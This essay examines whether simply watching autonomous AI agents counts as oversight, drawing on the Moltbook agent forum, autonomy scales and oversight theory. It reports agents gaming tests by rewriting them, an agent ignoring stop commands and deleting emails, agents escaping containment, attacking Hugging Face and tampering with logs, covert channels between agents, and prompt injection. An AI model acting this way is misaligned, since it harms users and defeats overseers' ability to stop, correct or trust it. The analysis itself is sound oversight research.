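# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: is it enough to observe?

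## What AI agents are, and what an observer can and cannot do

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Agents write posts, comment and vote. Under the forum's rules, people may read it but not write there. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched the site on 28 January 2026 with the tagline "Humans welcome to observe", which *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) quotes from the homepage.

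The same role also exists outside forums. AI agents now work for hours or days without fresh instructions, and the people around them often see little more than a record of the work. Some people think watching can be adequate human oversight, while others think oversight requires the power to question an agent, stop it, approve its actions or set its rules. They disagree partly because "observer" can refer to several quite different positions, and they do not always mean the same one.

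### Moltbook's rules

Moltbook works much like Reddit, with threaded discussions sorted into topic communities called submolts. Only agents can post or comment, according to Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*. Huamani (2026) explained in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program installed on the owner's computer that can open files there and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it instructions and can shut it down.

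*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions for the agent. The agent then registers with a single request to the site's API, the interface through which programs use it, and needs no credentials. A human verifies the agent by email and with a post on X. From then on, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it, checking the feed and possibly commenting or posting.

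Accounts differ on whether an agent on Moltbook must be linked to a human. The Week's *Moltbook* says that each agent must have a human user behind it, while *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes the link to a human operator as optional. The site's own figures fit the second description better, since in June 2026 it counted about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human. The site also bans human posts, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the first two months, found no way to tell an autonomous agent from an account operated by a person.

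Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. It did not disclose the price, and it hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The purchase gave one of the largest technology companies control of the forum's rules and the ability to shut it down.

### Agents, and how they exchange messages

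An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps to pursue a task. A tool is any software that lets the model act on its surroundings, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Definitions of agents differ mainly in wording. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes them as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and that operate and act in an environment. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that an agent plans and that it pursues its goals "over multiple iterations".

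Oversight of AI agents is pressing because they can use tools. A chatbot that recommends a flight leaves the traveller to buy the ticket, but an agent with a browser and a stored payment card can buy it itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often do harm only when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can do harm directly.

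Agents exchange messages in public, as on Moltbook, where they post and read each other's posts through the site's API. They also call on one another directly. Feng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot sends a request to a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. They define an agent's "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so the medical agent's user is the chatbot, not the person who asked the question. That person may never see the messages between the two agents.

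Common standards make such exchanges easier to build. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Six, all products for businesses, supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol for messages between agents.

### Being able to act and being left to act

Feng and colleagues distinguish between an agent's capability, autonomy and agency. Capability is how well the agent performs on tests. Autonomy is the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. Agency depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and high autonomy. One with a dozen tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

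Companies have a practical reason to separate what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a job but still has to get permission first. They give each agent separate ratings for capability and permission. The capability rating sets an upper limit on the permission rating but does not otherwise determine it.

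Permission does not determine how much damage a mistake can do, though. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the need for human approval depends on the workflow's design, but whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself. For example, a manager's approval does not make a deleted file recoverable.

### One task, five roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang base their scale of autonomy on what the user still has to do. They describe five user roles (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and illustrate them all with the same example, in which the user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. In each case, the agent has the same model, computer and tools for browsing, running code and writing documents.

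A user who acts as an operator does the planning and most of the work. For example, the user opens a browser, and the agent suggests search queries. The user reads reports and asks the agent for summaries, then opens a code editor to chart some data, and the agent offers to complete lines of code. The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion.

When the user acts as a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent encounters a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts repeating searches or inventing references, the user can take over its work at any moment.

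A user acting as a consultant advises the agent but no longer shares the work. The agent plans and carries out the research over a long stretch, while asking the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over the task or freely edit the agent's output.

The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Before the work starts, the user can specify which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. An agent writing a report, for example, displays its plan for information only. It asks the user for a password or an access key, then asks them to confirm that the report will be a casual document in bullet points. An approver has less say than a consultant, who might have specified the format in the first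 place.

An observer makes the request and receives a finished report. In between, the agent plans, changes its plan, downloads datasets, analyses them, draws the charts and rewrites the text several times. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way round.

According to Feng and colleagues, an observer can monitor the agent through activity logs and use an emergency off-switch to shut off all of its activity, but cannot give input or change the course of the work. Suppose an observer sees in the logs, an hour in, that the agent has built its analysis on the wrong dataset. A collaborator would take a minute to tell the agent to use the right one. The observer can only let the agent finish a report that is wrong or shut down the whole job.

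*Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which would make the observer hypothetical. Staufer and colleagues, however, apply the five roles to products on the market and place some browser agents and business agents at the top level. The disagreement is mostly about how to measure autonomy. On the Feng scale, an agent reaches the fifth level when its design gives the user no way to get involved, and even a fairly mediocre agent can meet that description. Staufer and colleagues put Perplexity's browser agent Comet at the fourth to fifth level because it proceeds on its own after the user sends a request, and the user cannot easily steer it until it finishes.

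Real products do not always come with the off-switch either. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no such control for four agents that run autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n). Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The researchers worked from public documents and did not test the products, so some agents may have stop controls that the documents don't mention. A person who can read an agent's logs but cannot stop it has less control than the observer on the Feng scale.

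### Before the act or during it

Two arrangements come up often in arguments about oversight. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a human must approve an action before an agent takes it. Under supervision by exception, often called "human on the loop", agents act freely while a human watches and may interrupt. The approver in the Feng scheme uses prior approval, at least for the actions on the list. The observer uses a minimal form of supervision by exception, with only one, very blunt way to interrupt.

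Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, three for programmers asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five of the 30 offered a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live.

The ExxonMobil scale shows how easily one label can cover both arrangements. At its third level, which Zheng and colleagues nickname "eyes on", an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the harm. At the fourth, "mind on", people set the goals and limits beforehand and stay available for exceptions, but nobody approves or oversees individual steps. This is weaker than supervision by exception as defined above, because people wait to be called instead of watching the agent.

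### Seven separate powers

Scales like these rank human involvement from more to less. An observer's position is easier to judge by considering each power separately, because a person can hold most of them without the others, as the example of Moltbook shows.

| Power | What its holder can do | Who has it on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | See what agents do and write | Anyone, for public posts |
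| Asking | Put a question to an agent and get an answer | An owner, away from the forum |
| Flagging | Alert someone who has the authority to act | Anyone who can reach an owner or the operators |
| Stopping | Pause or shut down one agent or many | An owner, for his or her own agent; the operators, for all of them |
| Approving | Agree or refuse before an action happens | An owner who has set the agent up to ask first |
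| Setting rules | Decide in advance what agents may or must do | Owners and the operators, through instruction files |
| Posting | Write messages where agents will read them | Agents only, under the rules |

Stop power, the ability and authority to pause or shut down one or more agents, does not depend on posting rights. A forum moderator can suspend accounts without writing a comment. Within days of Moltbook's launch, its operators took the site offline to repair a security hole and reset every agent's access key. This halted all agent activity on the forum and did not require posting.

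Observers who can post messages but cannot stop an agent are just as common. Someone with an account on an ordinary forum can tell an agent that it is about to make a mistake, but can do nothing more if the agent carries on. Most agents on Moltbook are in the same position towards one another. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes each submolt as having an owner, moderators and ordinary users. Ordinary users can comment and vote. Owners and moderators can also pin or feature a post, which changes what other agents see without adding a comment.

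The power to set rules is the easiest to overlook, perhaps because people use it before anything happens. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which an owner sets an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners write these files more tightly than others, but an owner who is not allowed to post on the forum can still decide which topics the agent discusses and what position it takes. The rule that humans may only observe therefore restricts the general public far more than it restricts owners. The operators have a similar power through the checklist that agents fetch every 30 minutes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that changes to its hard limits altered agents' behaviour at once.

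Flagging a problem is only as useful as the response to it. In the first week of the forum Moltbook, Gal Nagli, of the security company Wiz, discovered that he could access users' credentials and edit any post on the site. He had no authority over Moltbook, but he told the people who did and helped them patch the flaws, as Huamani reported. If nobody there had read his message, he would have known about the flaws without being able to fix them.

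### Three kinds of observer

A member of the public has the least access. On Moltbook, they can only read the public posts. The site also carried private messages between agents, which Nagli could read only because of the security hole. Owners have the configuration files and can see most of what their agents do off the forum, but the public cannot. A reader who sees an alarming post usually cannot tell whether the agent went on to do anything, or whether its owner told it to write the post.

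An owner can do much more than an observer, but only with their own agent. Because OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, the owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch the program off. Since March 2026, Moltbook's terms have also made users fully responsible for what their agents do, Digital Today reported. But owners cannot control the other agents that theirs talk to, and they may not be watching their own. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind a site that claimed more than 1.6 million agents, and Nagli said that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. If the site has not verified a human behind an agent, it may be unclear who the owner is.

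Owners who check on their agents may find little information. In the index of 30 products, ten agents gave detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, and six gave only summaries of their reasoning. Twelve provided no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

A company's monitoring staff are the third kind of observer. They may work for the firm that runs a forum, the developer of an agent, or a business that has deployed its own agents. They can look across many accounts at once, which neither a public reader nor a single owner can do, and their employer can suspend an agent or change the rules. Some monitoring staff have the authority to stop an agent themselves, while others can only pass an alert to someone who does.

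Staufer and colleagues note that when businesses build agents with tools such as HubSpot's Breeze, the provider cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. On Moltbook, it was unclear how much of the monitoring people did themselves, because Schlicht had largely handed the running of the site to his bot, Clawd Clawderberg, according to The Week.

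### Enough for what?

Whether observing is enough depends first on its purpose. A researcher who wants to learn how agents behave in groups needs read access and perhaps nothing else. An investigator who has to reconstruct a failure needs complete logs but not an off-switch. Observing is not enough for someone whose job is to prevent a fraudulent payment, because they must also be able to block it before the money moves.

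The stakes matter as much. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where people can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where people cannot undo the effects. If an observer notices a mistake ten minutes late, the delay does very little harm in the repository but could do a great deal in the chemical process.

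Whether watching is enough also depends on who else can intervene. A public reader's lack of power over an agent is no cause for concern if an attentive owner can stop the agent and the forum's staff can suspend it, but it is if the owner has forgotten that the agent exists and the staff have delegated their job to another agent. The adequacy of watching in any particular arrangement therefore depends on its purpose, the stakes, and which of the other six powers somebody else holds and is in a position to use.

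## The case for letting agents act and talk while people only watch

People who argue for leaving agents alone have quite different settings in mind, such as a public forum, a software company or a sealed test environment. Hardly any of them want agents that nobody can stop. Most assume, often without saying so, that an owner or a company keeps an off-switch, and they are arguing about what people should do when they aren't using it.

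### Learning what agents do by themselves

Two days after Moltbook opened, the blogger Scott Alexander made the research argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, describing the forum as the first large-scale experiment in AI society. Researchers already knew that AI models can behave oddly outside their usual role as helpful assistants. Anthropic, for example, had acknowledged that two copies of its model Claude, asked to talk about whatever they wanted, drifted into discussing cosmic bliss.

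Earlier experiments with groups of agents were much smaller. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, researchers at Stanford and Google put 25 agents in a simulated town in 2023 and had to prompt them a good deal. On Moltbook, the agents came with different owners, jobs and files. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. Keeping people out of such an experiment is useful because agents respond to any person who joins a thread, which makes it harder to tell what they would have written to each other.

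Alexander also thought that open conversation between agents gives early warning of misbehavior. He drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain runs many agents. In the worse version, the agents exchange packages of numbers from inside the model, which people cannot read, so they can plot with little risk of discovery. In the better version, they have to write to each other in something like the messaging app Slack, where the company's staff can read the messages and "nip incipient misbehavior in the bud". This supports making agents talk where people can read them, but it relies on readers who can also intervene, as OpenBrain's staff can.

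Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Welcome to Moltbook*, agreed that it was good for all this to happen in the open and mostly in English. He thought the damage would fall almost entirely on people who had chosen to run risky software, and that it was better to discover problems while agents were still fairly harmless. But he did not think watching would be enough. In his view, Moltbook had already shown that letting everything happen on its own is "not fine".

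Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, gave the most quoted reaction, calling Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently ("takeoff" refers to a period of runaway AI progress). He was expressing amazement rather than arguing about oversight, and Platformer reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake. Futurism reported that he later called the site a dumpster fire and advised people not to run the software on their computers. He still maintained that a network of 150,000 capable agents sharing a permanent record was unprecedented and that its effects would be very hard to anticipate. That is as good a reason to be able to shut such a network down as it is to watch it.

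Matt Schlicht, who launched the site, had reasons that had little to do with research. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he told the New York Times he wanted his own agent to have a purpose beyond managing to-do lists and answering emails. According to *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview with him, he described the forum as a "third space" where agents spend time together after working for their owners. He also hoped it would become entertainment, a sort of Tamagotchi crossed with Pokémon. Of everyone mentioned here, Schlicht comes closest to defending watching as the proper human role, but he meant that role for the forum's audience. Owners kept control of their agents, and he planned a moderation system to check posts before they appeared.

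The main problem with treating Moltbook as an experiment is that nobody can be sure people left the agents alone. Schlicht acknowledged that anyone with an access key could post as an agent. Owners could also tell their agents what to write, and Alexander supposed that their instructions ranged from "post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy word for word. He still thought much of the activity was real, because his own agent wrote similar comments when he sent it to the forum, and because too many comments arrived too quickly for people to have written them all.

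These reasons support conclusions about the forum as a whole much better than conclusions about any one post. Alexander warned that a human might have initiated any particularly interesting post, and Mowshowitz thought that the more viral a post was, the more likely it was to be fake. This is a problem for the early-warning argument, because alarming posts tend to spread. Even a post that an agent did write may be untrue. One owner said that his agent had described a conversation with him that never took place. The agents also may not have been interacting much. Lichtenberg reported an estimate by David Holtz of Columbia University that 93.5% of their comments received no reply.

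### When a person's advice makes the result worse

Feng and colleagues, whose scale of autonomy ends with the user as an observer, say one reason to build an agent that takes no input is that the user may not understand the material. Suppose an agent is combining hundreds of economic datasets for a report, and the datasets define employment in slightly different ways. A user who only half understands the differences tells it to drop a series that looks wrong, which introduces an error the agent would have avoided.

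Feng and colleagues make this point cautiously. They write that it "may be possible to demonstrate" the effect in some scenarios, but they report no experiment that does so. They also say that the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since simple errors can compound over many steps when nobody corrects them. They keep the emergency off-switch, so they are not defending oversight by watching alone.

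The proposed test of autonomy, in its basic form, would not settle whether human help lowers an agent's score. An evaluator first runs the agent alone and adds help only if it falls short of a pass mark. An agent that passes alone never receives help, so the evaluator does not learn how it would have scored with it. To find out, someone would have to run the same tasks with and without help and compare the results.

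A more basic objection is that people who do not understand the work are also worse at watching it. A user who cannot follow an analysis well enough to advise on it will often be unable to tell from the logs when to stop the agent. The argument also applies only to advice on the work itself. Someone who knows no statistics can still decide whether the agent should email the results to a stranger.

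### Work that does not wait for people

Human approval can be slow. If an agent needs ten approvals to finish a job, and each one waits an hour for a busy manager, the job takes ten hours longer. In his book *No One Works Here*, Paul Cheek of the MIT Sloan School of Management argues that firms fall behind their rivals if they insist on involving a person in choices that AI could handle more efficiently, according to MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*.

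Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, calls operations that agents run largely unattended "twilight factories." In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick (2026) observes that people generally had to decide what work to give AI, even when it could do hours of work, but that this is no longer always true. He also sees risk in the change, and in the same essay he recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He presents the future as depending on how people choose to use or constrain AI.

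The name echoes "dark factory", a manufacturing term for a plant where robots, which do not need to see, work with the lights off. In software, the term means that no human even looks at the code that agents produce, as the programmer Simon Willison explained in a February 2026 blog post. One of these teams works at StrongDM, a company that builds security infrastructure. The team's two rules are that humans must not write code or review it, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*.

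Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, describes how the team replaced human review. At first, the agents had to pass ordinary tests, but they took shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or it could rewrite the test to match its code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Another AI model evaluates how well the software handles them. The team measures success by "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

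This is the strongest form of the speed argument, because StrongDM has replaced the reviewer with scenarios. The team can run thousands of them an hour, whereas a person who spent one minute on each could check only sixty. McCarthy's case depends on whether errors accumulate over long runs of work. He says they used to, until the product collapsed, but that from October 2024, with a new version of Claude 3.5, long runs began to "compound correctness" instead. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, expect errors to compound when nobody intervenes. McCarthy bases his claim on his team's experience and gives no error rates for its software, so readers cannot tell how far it applies elsewhere.

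StrongDM is an odd example of people only watching, since its engineers have stopped reading the code. They still set the rules by writing the specifications and scenarios that drive the agents. Visitors to Moltbook, by contrast, can read what the agents write but can't set their rules.

Willison, quoted in skybrian-links' *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, asked how it could be sensible to leave code unreviewed when AI models are so prone to "inhuman mistakes". The scenarios only partly address this concern. They can catch failures that somebody thought to describe, but a reviewer may notice others. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a legal objection, arguing that the practice inverts how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

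Other engineers want the speed of a software factory without giving up review. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani describes many agents working at once, with all their work reviewed before it reaches customers. Elsewhere, Osmani says a factory is useful partly because it can stop production when human review falls behind, whereas StrongDM would remove the reviewer. According to Infrastructure as Code, practitioners at an invited meeting in July 2026 were still arguing about whether true dark factories existed yet.

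Faster agents do not always make an organisation faster, either. Executives told Mollick that teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. But *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that these teams were also causing political infighting and raising urgent questions about how to coordinate everyone's work. If a company removes the wait for a reviewer, the finished work may wait for the legal department instead.

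### Mistakes that stay inside

Feng and colleagues give a second reason for building agents that take no input. Careful development may be justified if an agent runs in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where nothing it does can affect the outside world. An observer who notices a mistake too late then loses only some computing time, and may learn from the mistake.

StrongDM built something close to this, a "Digital Twin Universe" of copies of six services that its software depends on, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. The copies imitate the real services' behavior, even in unusual cases. An agent's software can delete every file in the imitation Google Drive without any customer losing a document, so the team can test failures that would be dangerous on the live service. A person has little reason to approve each step in this setting.

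The obvious objection is that containment can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that nobody should assume any single security control is fully robust. Even when containment works, useful work usually has to leave the test environment eventually. StrongDM's agents may make their mistakes among imitation services, but any mistake that the scenarios miss ships with the finished product.

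Moltbook was never a closed environment. Its agents ran on their owners' machines, so some enthusiasts bought cheap Mac Minis just to quarantine them, Lichtenberg reported. Schlicht admitted that an agent that helped prepare its owner's tax return could reveal the owner's income on the forum. Mowshowitz advised owners either to connect an agent to Moltbook or to give it information they would not want stolen, but never both.

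An owner's off-switch may not be easy to reach, either. Mowshowitz relays the story of an agent that was told to save the environment, began spamming the forum and locked its owner out of his accounts. It stopped only when a friend unplugged the small computer running it. Mowshowitz suspects that someone staged the episode and that it then got out of hand, so it is weak evidence of what agents do by themselves. But it does illustrate that people who say an owner can always switch an agent off are assuming the owner can reach the switch.

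Containment also conflicts with the research argument. Clark valued Moltbook because its agents met in the messy real world, with real owners and real tasks. Sealing them off would make their mistakes less dangerous, but researchers would learn less about how agents behave outside containment.

### Letting agents talk to each other

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic", though it can create risk. The company trains its most advanced models to communicate through a collaboration tool that it provides. A model working on a large task can start a few subagents, give each part of the work and exchange information with them. This lets the models work faster, and having a person relay every message would cancel that gain.

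Moltbook offers a small example of the benefits. One agent created a section for reporting bugs in the site, and others began filing structured error reports there. According to TBPN Digest, Schlicht said this got bugs fixed faster than any human-staffed process would have. Alexander was less sure that agents need a global forum. He thought agents on the same project clearly have reasons to talk, but most agents on Moltbook ran on the same model, so it was unclear why one would know a trick that another did not.

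The best evidence against a relaxed view of agents' communication comes from OpenAI's investigation. In rare cases during training, agents communicated through improvised channels when the official tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in shared infrastructure, perhaps as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present and start using the same place to collaborate. OpenAI believes that agents developed this habit by training with the official tool, where working with other agents is useful.

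OpenAI then measured how often this happened during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Someone who only counted unauthorised messages would therefore have missed that the problem was getting worse. In response, OpenAI is increasing its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, but it is not relying on that alone. It is also restricting network access and changing how it trains the models.

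More autonomous agents may give observers less to read. Feng and colleagues suggest that if a system contained only agents at the highest of their autonomy levels, those agents might communicate very little, which would make the system hard to steer, debug or audit. They expect a mix of levels, or many agents designed to collaborate, to work better.

### Do agents have an interest in being left alone?

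Schlicht sometimes spoke as if agents could benefit from free time and company. Fortune reported that he wrote that he wanted bots to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind. Relaxing", and Lichtenberg writes that Schlicht felt his assistant deserved to do something ambitious. Schlicht does not seem to have argued that an agent can enjoy leisure. These remarks may have been just affectionate, since he also planned to turn the site into entertainment and a login service for agents.

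Some agents made the case more directly. One founded "The Claw Republic", which it called the first government and society of its kind, and others discussed working without pay. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote a widely shared post asking for encrypted spaces that neither the server nor humans could read. It later explained, in a message that Mowshowitz reproduces, that it wanted privacy from third parties and not from its owner, who could read everything it wrote. It called agent and owner together "the unit of trust".

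The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argued that for many questions it does not matter whether AIs are conscious, because they act as if they had wants and goals. This is a good reason to take their behaviour seriously when predicting what they will do, but a much weaker reason for people to owe them freedom of association.

The agents' own posts are hard to take as evidence, because a model can write about wanting freedom without wanting anything. Lichtenberg reported Willison's view that much of the talk about consciousness came from science fiction in the models' training data. Some of the posts may also have had human motives behind them. Platformer found that several posts about private communication appeared to promote commercial services. Alexander asked his agent whether its posts were genuine, and it answered that they were probably partly genuine and partly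 imitation. He pointed out that nobody knows how to interpret that answer either. He did not claim that the agents were conscious or had moral worth.

Pope Leo XIV raised a different objection on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. For example, if an agent had a legal right to post on a forum and revealed a client's tax return, its owner could blame the agent's choice, and the forum's operators could say they had no right to silence it. This objection does not depend on whether agents have experiences, since someone who believes they do could still want a particular person to answer for what an agent posts.

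## The case that watching without authority is not oversight

Critics of observer-only roles argue that the purpose of oversight is to prevent or correct harm. Correcting harm requires the power to change what happens next, and a person who can only watch lacks that power. They conclude that watching without authority is not oversight, though it may be useful for research or entertainment.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument most fully. It treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and concludes that a "mere observer" is not enough, because such a person could only watch the harm happen.

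The argument depends heavily on that choice of aim. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could have other aims, such as accountability or more accurate decisions, and that other definitions could work. A company that wants a record of what an agent did can get one from a person with no power over the agent. The argument applies to people who can read and do nothing else, such as the public on Moltbook and staff who monitor agents without the authority to stop them. It does not rule out oversight by the observer on the Feng scale, who has an emergency off-switch.

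### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to do something to avert the risk (causal power), know when to do it (epistemic access), be able to go through with it (self-control), and want to do it (fitting intentions).

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much is enough depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that recommends university applicants might only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. "Pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, do not count. Examples are a stop button that doesn't work and objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default.

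Public readers of Moltbook have no direct causal power and cannot even upvote a post (Buntz, 2026, *Open season*). Owners have much more power, though sometimes less than they think. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway. It ignored her remote commands to stop and deleted hundreds of messages (OECD, 2026, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*). "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). She could send commands from her phone, but she needed the computer to stop the agent.

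An employee who monitors an agent has causal power if the job includes the authority to suspend the agent. An employee who can only send alerts to a manager has causal power only if the manager reads the alerts and acts on them.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to act, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The knowledge need not be perfect. A reader who sees an agent post what looks like a password may not know whether it is real, who owns the agent or whom to tell. The owner can check the agent's files and may recognise the password at once.

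When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff presumably had the power to shut them down but did not know they needed to. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that the agents had also tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating from the test's scoring system, so even an attentive employee could not have trusted every record.

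Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. An owner whose agent works through the night does not meet this condition while asleep. Public readers may be alert, but they come and go as they please, so nobody can count on one being there. A company can do better by putting employees on shifts, provided the work is bearable.

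An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks and properly considers other people's interests. Some readers visit a forum for amusement and would be delighted if the agents did something outrageous. An owner whose agent advertises a product may not mind that it is spamming everyone else. An employee may fear being blamed for an expensive shutdown. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must check an AI system for unfairness but also invite only the best candidates, two duties that can conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

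A public reader therefore fails the first condition, however well informed. An owner or employee can meet all four, but doesn't automatically do so. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and an overseer has to be effective enough for the setting. They hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and that one who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer.

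Some evidence suggests that lacking power affects how people see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, so they do not establish that powerless observers actually know less.

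### Meaningful human control

An older theory considers the whole system, including the people who design and use it, instead of the individual overseer. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and that a person's presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but hardly controls it.

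Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Good results do not prove that it does. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without fail, by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system tracks the right things only if its behaviour would change when those things changed.

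The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to both understand what it can do and recognise that others may hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends any misuse, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person meets both requirements.

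Moltbook does fairly well on tracking if the relevant reasons are its operators', since agents respond quickly to changes in their checklist. It does less well if the reasons are an owner's. An owner may have a good reason to keep a client's name off the forum, but the agent also reads a lot of text from strangers. Some of it may be prompt injection, which is text that someone has placed there so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. An agent that follows such text is responding to a stranger's reasons instead of its owner's. A member of the public whose home address appears in a post also has a reason that ought to count, but no way to tell the agent.

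The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. Most registered agents have no verified human behind them, and a verified owner may know little about what the agent can do. The condition could hold for one agent whose owner understands it and accepts responsibility for it. But if forty agents with forty owners respond to one another in a thread, there may be nobody who understands the whole exchange, even if each owner understands their own agent. The operators could provide that understanding only if they knew the agents well enough to foresee how they would behave together.

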